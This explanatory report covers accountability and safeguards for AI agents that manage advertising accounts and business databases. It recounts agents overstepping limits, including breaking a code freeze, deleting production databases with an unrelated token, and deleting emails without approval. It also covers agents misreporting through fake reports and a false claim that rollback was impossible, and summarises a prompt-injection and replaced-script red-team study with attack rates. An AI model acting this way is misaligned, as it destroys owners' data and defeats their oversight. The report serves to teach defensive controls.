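# Accountability and trust when AI agents run marketing accounts and business databases

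## What do these agents do, and what does accountability mean here?

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that chooses and carries out actions over several steps. Businesses use agents to run advertising on platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, edit customer and order databases, and send messages to customers. These agents spend a company's money and change its records without a person directing each step. Accountability here means someone can determine whether an action followed the rules, and someone must answer for the action.

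Advertising platforms have only recently opened their accounts to outside agents. Meta did so in April 2026 and let agents create and edit campaigns from the first day (PPC Land, 2026). TikTok followed in May, and its head of product marketing said that customers' own agents could now plan, launch and optimise campaigns "without manual intervention", according to Digiday's *TikTok launches MCP server to let AI agents run campaigns*. Platforms differ in what they permit. Ten of the 23 tools that X offers to agents can change a live account, according to *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (Rijo, 2026). *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that Google's official connection still could not change budgets.

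### How an agent changes a campaign

One program reads from or changes another through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the other program accepts, each in a fixed form. Until recently, a company needed engineers to write these requests for every platform it used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes much of that work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it as an open standard for two-way connections between data sources and AI tools. A platform runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools with a description of each. The agent's software passes this list to the language model. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the necessary details. The software sends these to the server, which makes the matching API request and returns the result. Each request by the agent to use a tool is called a tool call.

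The software must also show the platform on whose behalf it is making the request, so it sends an access token, a long string of characters that stands in for a login and carries particular permissions. Meta's *Get started* lists seven permissions for a token that connects an agent to the company's advertising tools, including separate ones for reading and managing advertisements. The account's owner can revoke a token without changing the password. Until the token is revoked, anyone who holds it has all the access it covers.

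A campaign is a group of advertisements that serve one objective. On Meta, a campaign contains ad sets, each with a budget and an audience, the people to whom the platform may show the advertisements. A shop can build an audience by uploading its customer list in hashed form, which scrambles the addresses so that the platform can match people without receiving the plain ones. The daily budget is the average amount the advertiser is willing to spend each day. Meta may spend up to 25 per cent more than this on a good day, according to Meta's *Budgets*. Google may spend up to twice the daily budget in a day for most campaigns, with a monthly ceiling of 30.4 times the daily budget, according to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*.

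Many tool calls only read data. Meta's *Ad creation and management* lists ads_get_ad_entities, which retrieves campaigns and their results. It also lists ads_update_entity, which changes an existing campaign, and ads_activate_entity, which switches on a paused one so that it starts spending money. Calls to these last two tools are write actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the agent. Business databases have the same division. A database keeps its records in tables, with a row for each order or customer and a column for each fact about it, such as the date or email address. Adding up last week's orders is a read. Changing a value in a customer's row is a write action, and so is adding an address to the list for Friday's email.

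Much of the commercial appeal of these agents comes from connecting marketing accounts to business databases. In *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026), an executive at the data company Snowflake describes agents that combine a firm's customer, sales and product data with its campaign results to find valuable audiences. Although this is a vendor describing its own product, it is a fair description of the work companies now give to agents.

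### A shop and its agent

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent that makes about 20 write actions a night. One night the agent queries the sales table and finds that a campaign has brought in more orders than usual. It reads the campaign's costs from the advertising platform and calculates that each order still earns more than was spent on advertising to get it. It concludes that the campaign's daily budget should rise from $200 to $240, which is an ordinary adjustment.

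Meta's API takes amounts in the smallest unit of the account's currency, so a $20 budget is sent as 2000 and a $240 budget should be sent as 24000. The agent multiplies 240 by 100, mistakes the result for dollars, and multiplies by 100 again. It sends 2400000, which the platform correctly interprets as $24,000 a day. The request is correctly formatted and the token has the right permission, so the platform reports success. Meta's tools create new campaigns in a paused state, but this one is already running, so the new budget takes effect without an activation step. With the 25 per cent margin, the platform may now spend up to $30,000 in a day, when the shop had meant to risk at most $300.

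The agent then marks a group of customers as "high value" in the database and schedules a discount email to everyone with that mark. The second step depends on the first, but the connection is easy to lose. A staff member who opens the email tool in the morning sees a list of high-value customers and has no reason to suspect that the agent chose them a few hours earlier.

Some of the night's 20 write actions matter far more than others. An action is consequential if its possible harm is large, widespread, legally significant or hard to reverse. The budget change is clearly consequential, and the email may be too, since the shop cannot recall it from customers' inboxes.

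### What came before agents

Advertisers automated their accounts long before this, mainly with fixed rules and automated bidding. A fixed rule pairs a condition with an action, such as pausing an advertisement if the cost per sale goes above $30. A person writes the rule in advance, and anyone can read it. Automated bidding makes a narrower decision far more often. Platforms sell much of their advertising space by auction, and the platform's own algorithm decides how much to offer in each auction, under a strategy that the advertiser picks. Meta's *Advantage Campaign Budget* lists several strategies, including a cap on costs and a minimum return on spending. A bidding algorithm can spend a budget badly, but it cannot increase the budget, for example from $200 to $24,000.

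Other software recommended changes and left a person to make them. The head of marketing at the advertising company PropellerAds argues in TechRadar's *Where should AI agents stop and human judgement begin?* that when a person accepts a recommendation, the decision is theirs and others can trace the reasoning. When an agent makes the change itself, it is less clear who decided and why. The article is an opinion piece from inside the industry and offers no measurements on this point, but the shop's case supports the argument, because nobody there decided on $24,000.

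An agent differs from the older automation mainly in choosing its own next step. Given an instruction as loose as "spend more on what is selling", it can go from a sales table to a budget to an email list in a sequence nobody wrote down beforehand. So the shop no longer has a short list of everything its automation might do.

The agent may also lack knowledge that experienced ad buyers take for granted. Meta's system goes through a learning phase after any substantial edit to an ad set, typically until it has recorded 50 of the events the campaign aims for, such as purchases. Changes to the budget, bidding, audience or ad can restart the phase. An agent that edits every night could therefore hold a campaign back, even if each change looks sensible. PPC Land quotes a Meta employee who told advertisers they would no longer need manual rules but also told them to remind their agents about the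 learning phase, which is in effect a manual rule.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

The shop's owner discovers the charge the next morning and wants to know what happened. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from a similar case. An agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, and a day later the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Someone has to find out what the agent did, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that in most deployed systems, nobody can answer these questions with confidence.

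The paper separates three terms that are often used interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with its policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. The paper divides it into five dimensions, from the recoverability of actions to the integrity of the evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The shop's owner can start an audit the morning after, but cannot then create trustworthy evidence that the system failed to produce or preserve the night before.

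Ordinary monitoring does not record enough to establish accountability. A dashboard entry that reads "budget update: success" would be true of the shop's bad night, but it would not show the amount, the sales figures behind the decision, or whether anyone had authorised a change of that size. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then rewrites it and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a successful attempt to get round the policy.

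Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This almost follows from their definitions, because a verdict based on evidence requires evidence. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, though, since a system may leave an excellent record that nobody examines. An older account of accountability explains what is missing in that case.

### Answering to someone

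*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 definitions of accountability in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. Much recent writing on AI nevertheless goes back to one source, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper about public bodies in the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is entitled to an account, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

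The relationship usually runs in stages. First the actor informs the forum, giving reasons if there has been a failure. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum may pass judgement. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine or disciplinary measures, or informal, such as a damaged reputation. They can also be favourable.

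Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some regard reporting and debate as enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of sanctions, even if none are imposed, distinguishes being called to account from merely providing information. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) likewise argues that there is no accountability for AI without sanction, because understanding what a powerful system did does not protect the people it affects. Kun also stresses that the system should be changed afterwards. In the shop's case, an inquiry that found the double conversion but left the code unchanged would have achieved little.

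On this account, a log does only part of the first stage. It can supply information, but it does not oblige anyone to explain the figure of 2400000, give any particular person the right to ask about it, or ensure that any consequences follow. Bovens makes a similar point about transparency in government, which gives forums the material they need but does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any specific forum. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications that use language models, adds the need for standards by which to judge conduct. If the shop never specified how large a change its agent may make, or which customers count as high value, the owner has little basis for judging what the agent did that night.

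The two decisions also call for different kinds of accountability. Cranefield and Oren trace one tradition of accountability to estate audits, where an auditor checked a steward's books against clear standards, and another to politics, where officials had to persuade an assembly that disputed the standards themselves. The $24,000 budget calls for the first kind, because it is wrong on any reading. The choice of which customers get the discount is closer to the second, because someone has to defend the criterion as well as show that the agent applied it.

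The owner can ask the model why it set that budget and will get a fluent answer, but that answer is another output of the model and needs checking against the record. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test of agents that work on customer records, describes a gap between saying and doing, as when an agent claims to have issued a refund but never calls the tool. Similarly, a morning summary reporting a rise to $240 would misstate what the agent did, even though it matched what the agent intended.

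Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful about software as a party to accountability. They want agents that can decide what information to keep, can give and demand accounts, and can improve as a result. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it may face sanctions, but this holds only if the agent weighs sanctions when it acts. The shop can and should revoke its agent's token or rewrite its instructions, but these are repairs to a system, and the prospect of them probably does not give a language model a reason to take care. Kun places the duty to answer on a "responsible party", which leaves room for the people and companies behind the AI. On present evidence, the safer reading for a business is that the agent can supply material for an account, but a person or a company has to give it.

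### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is how much people rely on a system, which can differ from its trustworthiness, or how much it deserves that reliance. After a month of nights without problems, the shop's owner may well stop reading the morning summary. Trust has then gone up, even though the fault in the handling of cents may have been there from the start, unnoticed because the agent had not yet changed a budget. An owner may also abandon an agent over an incident whose cause the developers have since removed.

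Accountability can affect both trust and trustworthiness. Cranefield and Oren report research on organisations in which the control that accountability brings improves performance, and better performance increases trust. In the same literature, giving an account also signals competence, which raises trust directly. Only the first route makes the organisation more trustworthy. The research concerns public agencies and other human institutions, so applying it to software is an assumption. The signalling effect calls for some caution with agents, because a detailed activity log can reassure a customer who has never opened it.

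## How often do such agents go wrong, and in what ways?

Nobody knows how often agents damage the accounts and databases they work on, because nobody counts the incidents systematically. Many of the known cases became public only when an angry owner described them online and reporters covered them. Researchers have also measured how often agents fail at office work, but in simulated companies.

### SaaStr's database, July 2025

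SaaStr runs an online community and events for founders of software companies. In July 2025 its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application for the community with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. By SaaStr's account, the work had taken more than 100 hours when things went wrong. The agent could reach the live database throughout, because Replit then used one database for both testing and real data. Lemkin had assumed that test data and real data were kept separate.

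On 18 July, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also imposed a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. When some of its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies from the live database.

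Lemkin then tried to find out whether he could recover the data. Replit has a rollback function, which returns a system to an earlier state, but the agent replied that rollback would not work for the database and that it had destroyed every earlier version. The reply was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by rolling back. SaaStr calls the reply deception but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so missing information would explain it just as well. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such a reply instead of relying on it.

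Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test and live databases. But when Lemkin tried again on 20 July to freeze all changes, the agent broke the freeze in their first exchange of the day.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It lost production data on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. Crane writes that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.

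The agent found mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. This required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the live database and the backups that Railway stored in the same place.

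The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the remaining data.

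In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the hosting company later recovered the database and that the customer is running again with all its data. The backups had only appeared to be gone. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's access, but Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds of token and says that PocketOS's had the broadest access possible. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Neither disputes that a token meant for web addresses could delete a live database, or that Railway's system carried out the request at once.

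This case shows how unreliable the public count of incidents is. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a monitor of AI incidents, which labels its own text as AI-generated. Its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, reports significant data loss but does not mention the later recovery. Anyone adding up losses from such entries would overstate this one and miss every incident that its owner did not disclose. Even a complete list would not give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many actions agents carry out without trouble.

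### Advertisements that changed after approval

After a bookstore's holiday advertisements began running on Meta, Meta's AI garbled the text and swapped a product photo that the store's marketing team had approved, Search Engine Journal reported. The team found out because people were sending the photographer messages calling the work "AI slop". Guy Hanson of the email marketing company Validity said that the tool had made a change nobody requested, but also that the store had no step for comparing live advertisements with the approved files.

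The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* names a marketer, Abigail Hogue, whose case is probably the same one. Around Valentine's Day, Meta's AI warped the products in a campaign she had photographed herself, and friends accused her of posting AI slop. She asked for a refund and was still waiting weeks later. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, a Meta representative called a bookstore's problem a one-off error when filing its refund request.

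The AI in this case belonged to Meta, and the bookstore was not using an agent of its own. The case still matters to businesses that do use one, because their agent and Meta's tools can change the same advertisement. Someone who reviews the agent's work before launch may approve a version that customers never see.

Other advertisers have had similar problems, which makes "one-off" hard to believe. For a week in June 2026, the outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement showing a bicycle with handlebars at both ends. According to Thubron's *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad*, REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in an AI tool. Marketing Brew (2026) reported that the agency Formada Social found that AI features came back on when it copied approved advertisements. The chief executive of the clothing company Snag told Glossy that Meta altered some of its advertisements even though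 Snag had opted out of every AI feature it could. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, reported that the agency Exverus had pulled live advertisements. One executive quoted in eMarketer's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* said that bugs of this kind had affected most of their 15 clients.

These reports show that the problem recurs, but not how often. Business Insider interviewed eight advertisers and agency executives for the investigation that The Next Web summarises, and all eight said that cleaning up after Meta's AI had become routine. Eight people with complaints are not a representative sample of Meta's customers, and Meta says that millions of advertisers find the tools valuable. Meta responded to the complaints by saying that AI can make mistakes and that advertisers must review what it produces.

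In November 2026, the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen found that Meta could take discount offers from a shop's website and show them in the shop's advertisements, even when the shop had turned promotions off in the advertisement it was copying. A separate setting elsewhere in Meta's software controls this, and its default overrode the shop's choice, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*.

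Good public reports of an agent overspending an advertising budget on its own are much rarer. Hutchinson mentions an AI tool that generated hundreds of videos at its user's expense, but gives no details. The Verge reported a better-documented case, which involved older automation. On Valentine's Day 2024, one of Meta's automated tools spent about 75 per cent of two clients' daily budgets within a couple of hours. The same number of views cost roughly ten times as much as usual, though the clients' budgets still limited the loss.

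### A deleted inbox and some stolen accounts

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent she was running on her own computer to sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut down the processes.

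Yue blamed the size of the real inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task fills that space, the agent's software condenses the earlier material, a step called compaction. Yue believes her instruction to wait was lost in the process. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. Her explanation fits the events, though she did not claim to have proved it.

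The same failure could easily happen in a marketing department. An agent may never need compaction when it tidies a list of 50 test contacts, but it may need it many times when it works through 200,000 customers. If the agent can also send email, the failure could lead to a mass mailing that nobody can recall.

Sometimes an outsider causes the failure on purpose. Meta introduced an AI support assistant across its advertising platform in March, and hackers claimed to have used it to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including that of the cosmetics chain Sephora. According to AdExchanger's *Meta’s Customer Disservice Bots; Paying For Performance*, they apparently just persuaded the assistant that they were the owners, and it linked new email addresses to the accounts as administrators. The assistant was designed to make such changes, but only for an account's real owners. Meta seems to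 have fixed the problem since.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Replit's agent produced a similar explanation that cited panic. Both replies spread widely, and Crane presents the one he received as the agent "on the record, in writing".

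A language model writes a reply by continuing the text it has been given. Here, that text included the deletion, the safety rules and Crane's question, which implied blame. An apology that compares the events with the rules is a natural continuation, whether or not the rules influenced the earlier decision. The model has no reliable access to how it reached that decision beyond any reasoning it wrote down at the time, which a person can also read.

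After an OpenClaw agent deleted her emails, Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes that reply and Yue's explanation that the agent had lost the instruction during compaction. If she is right, the agent did not have the rule when it deleted the emails, but had it again when it answered because her question had just repeated it.

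The PocketOS confession has a similar flaw. The agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands, but git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had sent a request to a hosting company. The purpose of the rule clearly covers deleting a database, but the wording does not, so the confession is slightly wrong. In Replit's case, Lemkin was able to test what the agent had told him about rollback and found it was false, but nobody can test whether the agent panicked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reasonably advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

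A confession can still suggest what to check. In the PocketOS case, the agent replied that it had not read Railway's documentation before acting, and a record of its tool calls would show whether that was true.

### What tests have measured

The most useful current figures come from tests built on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI, created the set. The tasks take place in 33 simulated workplaces with an average of more than 160 files each, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. They do not include marketing, but they resemble the work a shop gives its agent, which also has to find the right records, combine them, and produce something that other people will act on.

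A language model grades each result against criteria written by experts. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes two ways to combine the grades. Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which the agent meets every criterion at the first attempt. The mean score is the average share of criteria it meets, so partly correct work earns credit. An agent that met nine out of ten criteria on every task would have a mean score of 90 per cent and a Pass@1 of zero.

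In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best Pass@1, at 24.0 per cent, TechInformed reported. By October the best result had reached 68.6 per cent, according to *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls this a success rate without saying which measure it uses, and Mercor now ranks models by mean score, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. The best agent still fails about three in ten tasks if 68.6 per cent is a pass rate, or misses about three in ten criteria if it is a mean score.

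An agent's score does not reliably show whether it will cause harm. Yang and colleagues tested this by planting attacks in the simulated workplaces of 15 APEX-Agents tasks, which gave them 180 test cases. The agent receives an ordinary assignment, such as a company valuation, and can use the firm's files, email, calendar and chat. In some cases, a colleague with access to the shared folders has left a document containing instructions for the agent (prompt injection). In others, the colleague has replaced a script (a small program) that the user asks the agent to run. The attack succeeds if the agent does something the user never authorised, such as copying confidential client information somewhere the colleague can read it.

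The attacks succeeded 41 per cent of the time across 12 models. The table gives results for five of the models and the average for all 12.

| Model | Instructions planted in files or messages | Replaced script, immediate harm | All attacks | Mean task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 13% | 8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 100% | 28% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 87% | 33% | 0.88 |
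| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 100% | 52% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50% | 100% | 58% | 0.79 |
| Average of 12 models | 23% | 84% | 41% | 0.76 |

Some recent models have become good at ignoring instructions that they find in a document. GPT-6 Astra read the planted instructions in 80 per cent of those cases and never obeyed them. However, when the user told it to run a script that an attacker had replaced, it ran the replacement every time. It seems to have treated the user's request as permission to run whatever the script contained. Agents caught more of these attacks when the script was in readable code than when it was compiled and hard to inspect.

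Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest task score of all 12 models, but attacks on it still succeeded a third of the time. A manager who judged the models only by their finished work would have rated it the best. Yang and colleagues also found that agents often refused to send secrets to an outside address but would put them in a shared folder or a calendar entry, where a colleague who shouldn't see them could find them.

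Every unauthorised action in the study followed a planted attack, so the percentages do not show how often an agent would exceed its authority during ordinary work, as the PocketOS agent did. Yang and colleagues also ran each case only once per model. Zero successful attacks in 30 cases is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10 per cent.

### Ten good nights in a row

Pass@1 describes a single attempt, but the shop in the earlier example runs its agent every night. For repeated work, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, pass^k equals pᵏ. An agent that succeeds on 95 per cent of nights therefore has about a 60 per cent chance of ten good nights in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and about a 21 per cent chance of 30.

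The same arithmetic applies within a night. The shop's agent makes about 20 write actions a night, and the night is clean only if all of them are right. For 95 per cent of nights to be clean, the agent can make no more than one mistake in about 390 actions, an accuracy of about 99.74 per cent. An agent that got 99 per cent of its actions right would have a clean night only 82 per cent of the time, and ten clean nights in a row only 13 per cent of the time.

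Testers can estimate pass^k from repeated trials. If an agent attempts the same task ten times and fails once, half of the possible groups of five attempts exclude the failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50 per cent.

An agent's results on different nights are seldom independent. An agent that handles 19 kinds of job perfectly and always fails at a twentieth also averages 95 per cent across them, but a shop that gives it the same job every night will see either ten good nights or ten bad ones. The shop's mistake with cents is a failure of this kind. A run of good nights is therefore evidence mainly about the kinds of job the agent has already done. Yue's weeks of success with her test inbox were little evidence of how the agent would handle a larger one.

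### Five kinds of failure

The cases and tests suggest five kinds of failure, which differ in where the mistake begins. One is that the agent acts on a false or incomplete picture of the situation. Replit's agent got empty results from its queries and responded as if something had gone badly wrong. Yue's agent was probably missing the one instruction that mattered. The final action may look baffling on its own because the error happened earlier, in what the agent read or lost.

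An agent that gets the units wrong sends a correctly formatted request for the wrong amount, as with the shop's $24,000 budget. None of the real cases above involved this mistake. That may be because such mistakes are rare, or because advertisers who overspend settle privately with the platform.

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something that the system allows but nobody has permitted. The PocketOS agent had a working token but no permission to delete anything. Replit's agent could write to the database during a freeze. Meta's tools altered ads for companies that had opted out. In all three cases, people had stated their wishes in an instruction or a setting, but the software could still act against them.

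Manipulated input is also wrong data, but somebody supplies it deliberately, so it is harder to predict from experience. Ordinary errors occur at a fairly steady rate, whereas a person who finds that Meta's support assistant will hand over an account can keep repeating the trick until someone fixes the flaw.

False reporting usually accompanies another failure and makes it worse. Examples include the refund that was never issued, which Banerjee and colleagues use as an example, and the fake reports that Lemkin complained about. A false report can also do more damage than the original error. SaaStr's data was recoverable all along, and the greatest danger to it after the deletion was that Lemkin might believe the agent and stop trying to recover it.

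## Which limits hold even when the agent ignores its instructions?

Adding "Never set a daily budget above $300" to the agent's instructions would not have prevented the $24,000 budget. The agent meant to set $240, which obeys the rule, and went wrong only when it converted the amount into cents.

A control is a check in separate software that compares each request the agent sends with a fixed limit and refuses any request outside it. A spending cap that the platform enforces is a control, so it holds even if the model misreads or loses its instructions. An instruction, such as "Stay within budget" in a prompt, is text that the model takes into account when it chooses an action. It works only if the model still has the text, acts on it, and then sends a request that matches its decision.

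Instructions are still worth writing because good ones make mistakes rarer. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites research in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1 per cent. But a business also needs a way to contain the mistakes that still happen.

### How instructions get lost

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites two measurements that show how weak written rules can be. In one, from *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to reproduce what happened to Summer Yue's inbox. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), the software compacted it, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue.

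The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. These results make Yue's explanation more plausible, though they cannot prove what happened on her computer. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

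In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long records of chats, tool use and online research. The summaries kept 17 per cent of the constraints on average. Most of the models were open models well behind the best commercial ones, so this average does not predict how an agent that a business would buy today would perform. The one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the test. Emphatic wording helped only a little. For one model, marking the constraint as important raised its survival rate from 9 to 22 per cent.

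The length of the record mattered more. Some models kept about 90 per cent of constraints in 10,000-token records of tool use, and the share fell as the records grew. Yue's instruction had also worked on her small test inbox.

Developers can reduce the problem by storing constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list kept over 90 per cent of the constraints. Compliance rose from about 54 per cent, close to chance on their two-choice questions, to between 93 and 96 per cent. A business should ask its supplier for this feature, but should not treat the list as a control, because the model can still ignore it.

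The other measurement concerns rules that never had a control to enforce them. Yan studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code also has built-in controls, including "deny" rules that block a command before it runs. A deny rule can enforce the instruction "never run npm publish", because the forbidden command is always the same, but it can't enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to judge what counts as a secret.

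Yan found that about 84 per cent of the security rules had no matching built-in control, rising to 95.6 per cent when the control had to fit most closely. Some of these teams may have protected themselves with other software, and the study did not measure whether agents broke the rules. For a business, the more useful finding is that rules with a built-in control look identical on the page to rules without one. A manager who reads "never email customers who have opted out" in an agent's instructions cannot tell whether any software would stop such an email.

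### What the access token allows

The access token is the simplest place to put a limit, because a platform refuses any request the token does not cover. X divides its advertising permissions into ads.read and ads.write. An agent that only prepares reports needs only ads.read. If the owner leaves out ads.write, every attempt to change a campaign fails with an authorisation error.

The usual set-up gives the agent more access than that. Claude Code requests every permission that X's server lists unless the owner edits a configuration file. The web version of Grok fills in the permissions, and the owner has to delete any that aren't wanted. Meta tells developers to grant ads_management along with ads_read, so a developer who follows those instructions gives a reporting agent the power to change campaigns.

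A token can also cover too many accounts. A few weeks after Meta opened its connection, Jon Loomer's *AI Connectors Might Put Your Clients at Risk* warned that advertisers could choose which business an agent reached but not which advertising accounts within it. An agency with 30 clients' accounts under one business would have exposed all of them.

Google instead sets the limit through the tools its server offers. Google's documentation, as of October, describes the server as read-only, with three tools for finding accounts and retrieving data and none for making changes. But the person who connects it grants a general permission for Google Ads, which also covers changes. If the agent can run code and find the credentials, it can bypass the server, much as the PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file. Google also offers a companion tool that writes scripts for changing accounts.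 A company can sign the agent in as a Google Ads user with read-only access, so that Google refuses changes whether or not they go through the server.

### What the advertising platforms enforce

Google's server has since gained the four write tools that Rijo reported in November, and X's has grown from 23 tools to the 74 listed in its current documentation. The official servers now compare as follows.

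| Server | What an agent can change | How the owner can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A few things through four new tools, but not budgets | Sign in as a user with read access only |
| Meta | Campaigns, ad sets, ads, audiences and product catalogues, including budgets | Set rules for each advertising account or catalogue |
| X | Campaigns, budgets, targeting, audiences and creative material | Leave out the write permission |

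Meta offers the most detailed control of the three. An owner can let an agent read results while blocking it from changing budgets, campaigns or creative material, according to Levitan and Patel. Owners once had to set these rules one account at a time, but since July an agency's software can apply them to many accounts at once, including when a new client joins. An account can also start as read-only or with approval required, and its owner can widen the agent's permissions later.

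These rules have two weaknesses. First, the announcement describes them as switches that allow or block kinds of change and mentions no maximum amount, so an agent allowed to raise a budget by $40 may also raise it by $23,800. Second, the rules are for Meta's MCP server. The ads_management permission also works with Meta's ordinary advertising API, and a business should not assume that the rules stop requests sent directly to that API.

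X describes its write tools as safe by default because new campaigns always start paused. But the same server also gives the agent activate_campaign and activate_line_item, which turn on campaigns and line items (X's equivalent of ad sets). An agent can create a campaign and activate it in the next call, before anyone reviews it. The pause works as an approval step only if the owner blocks the agent from using the activation tools. X's ads.write permission covers campaign changes in general, so the owner needs other software to block those tools.

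A spending cap directly limits how much an agent can spend. Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying* quotes an executive at the agency KSM Media who worried that an agent might "blow a quarter's worth of budget in a weekend". It also reports that Bayer caps what its bots can spend, partly to stop them from relying too heavily on the company's older data suppliers.

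MCP.Directory's *AI Ad Management 2026* lists the caps that platforms themselves offer, including an account spending limit on Meta and an account budget on Google. For TikTok it lists only total and daily campaign budgets. An agent whose job is to change campaign budgets can raise them, so a cap on the whole account works better, as long as the agent's token cannot change it.

Suppose the shop sets its Meta account limit at $7,500 and resets it every month. By the tenth it has spent $2,100. If the agent then sets a daily budget of $24,000, Meta accepts it, and the campaign can spend the remaining $5,400 within hours. Reaching the limit also stops all the shop's other campaigns, including the profitable ones. The limit prevents the shop from spending $30,000 in a day, but the shop still loses most of a month's advertising money.

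An owner can also use Meta's automated rules, the fixed rules that advertisers relied on before agents. Meta lists actions that include pausing an advertisement and changing a budget, so a rule could pause any campaign that spends more than $300 in a day. It would act only after some of the money had been spent, and it offers no protection if the agent can delete it. PolicyLayer, which sells software for restricting agents, lists a tool for deleting these rules, called meta_delete_ad_rule, on one Meta server.

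### Checking the values in a call

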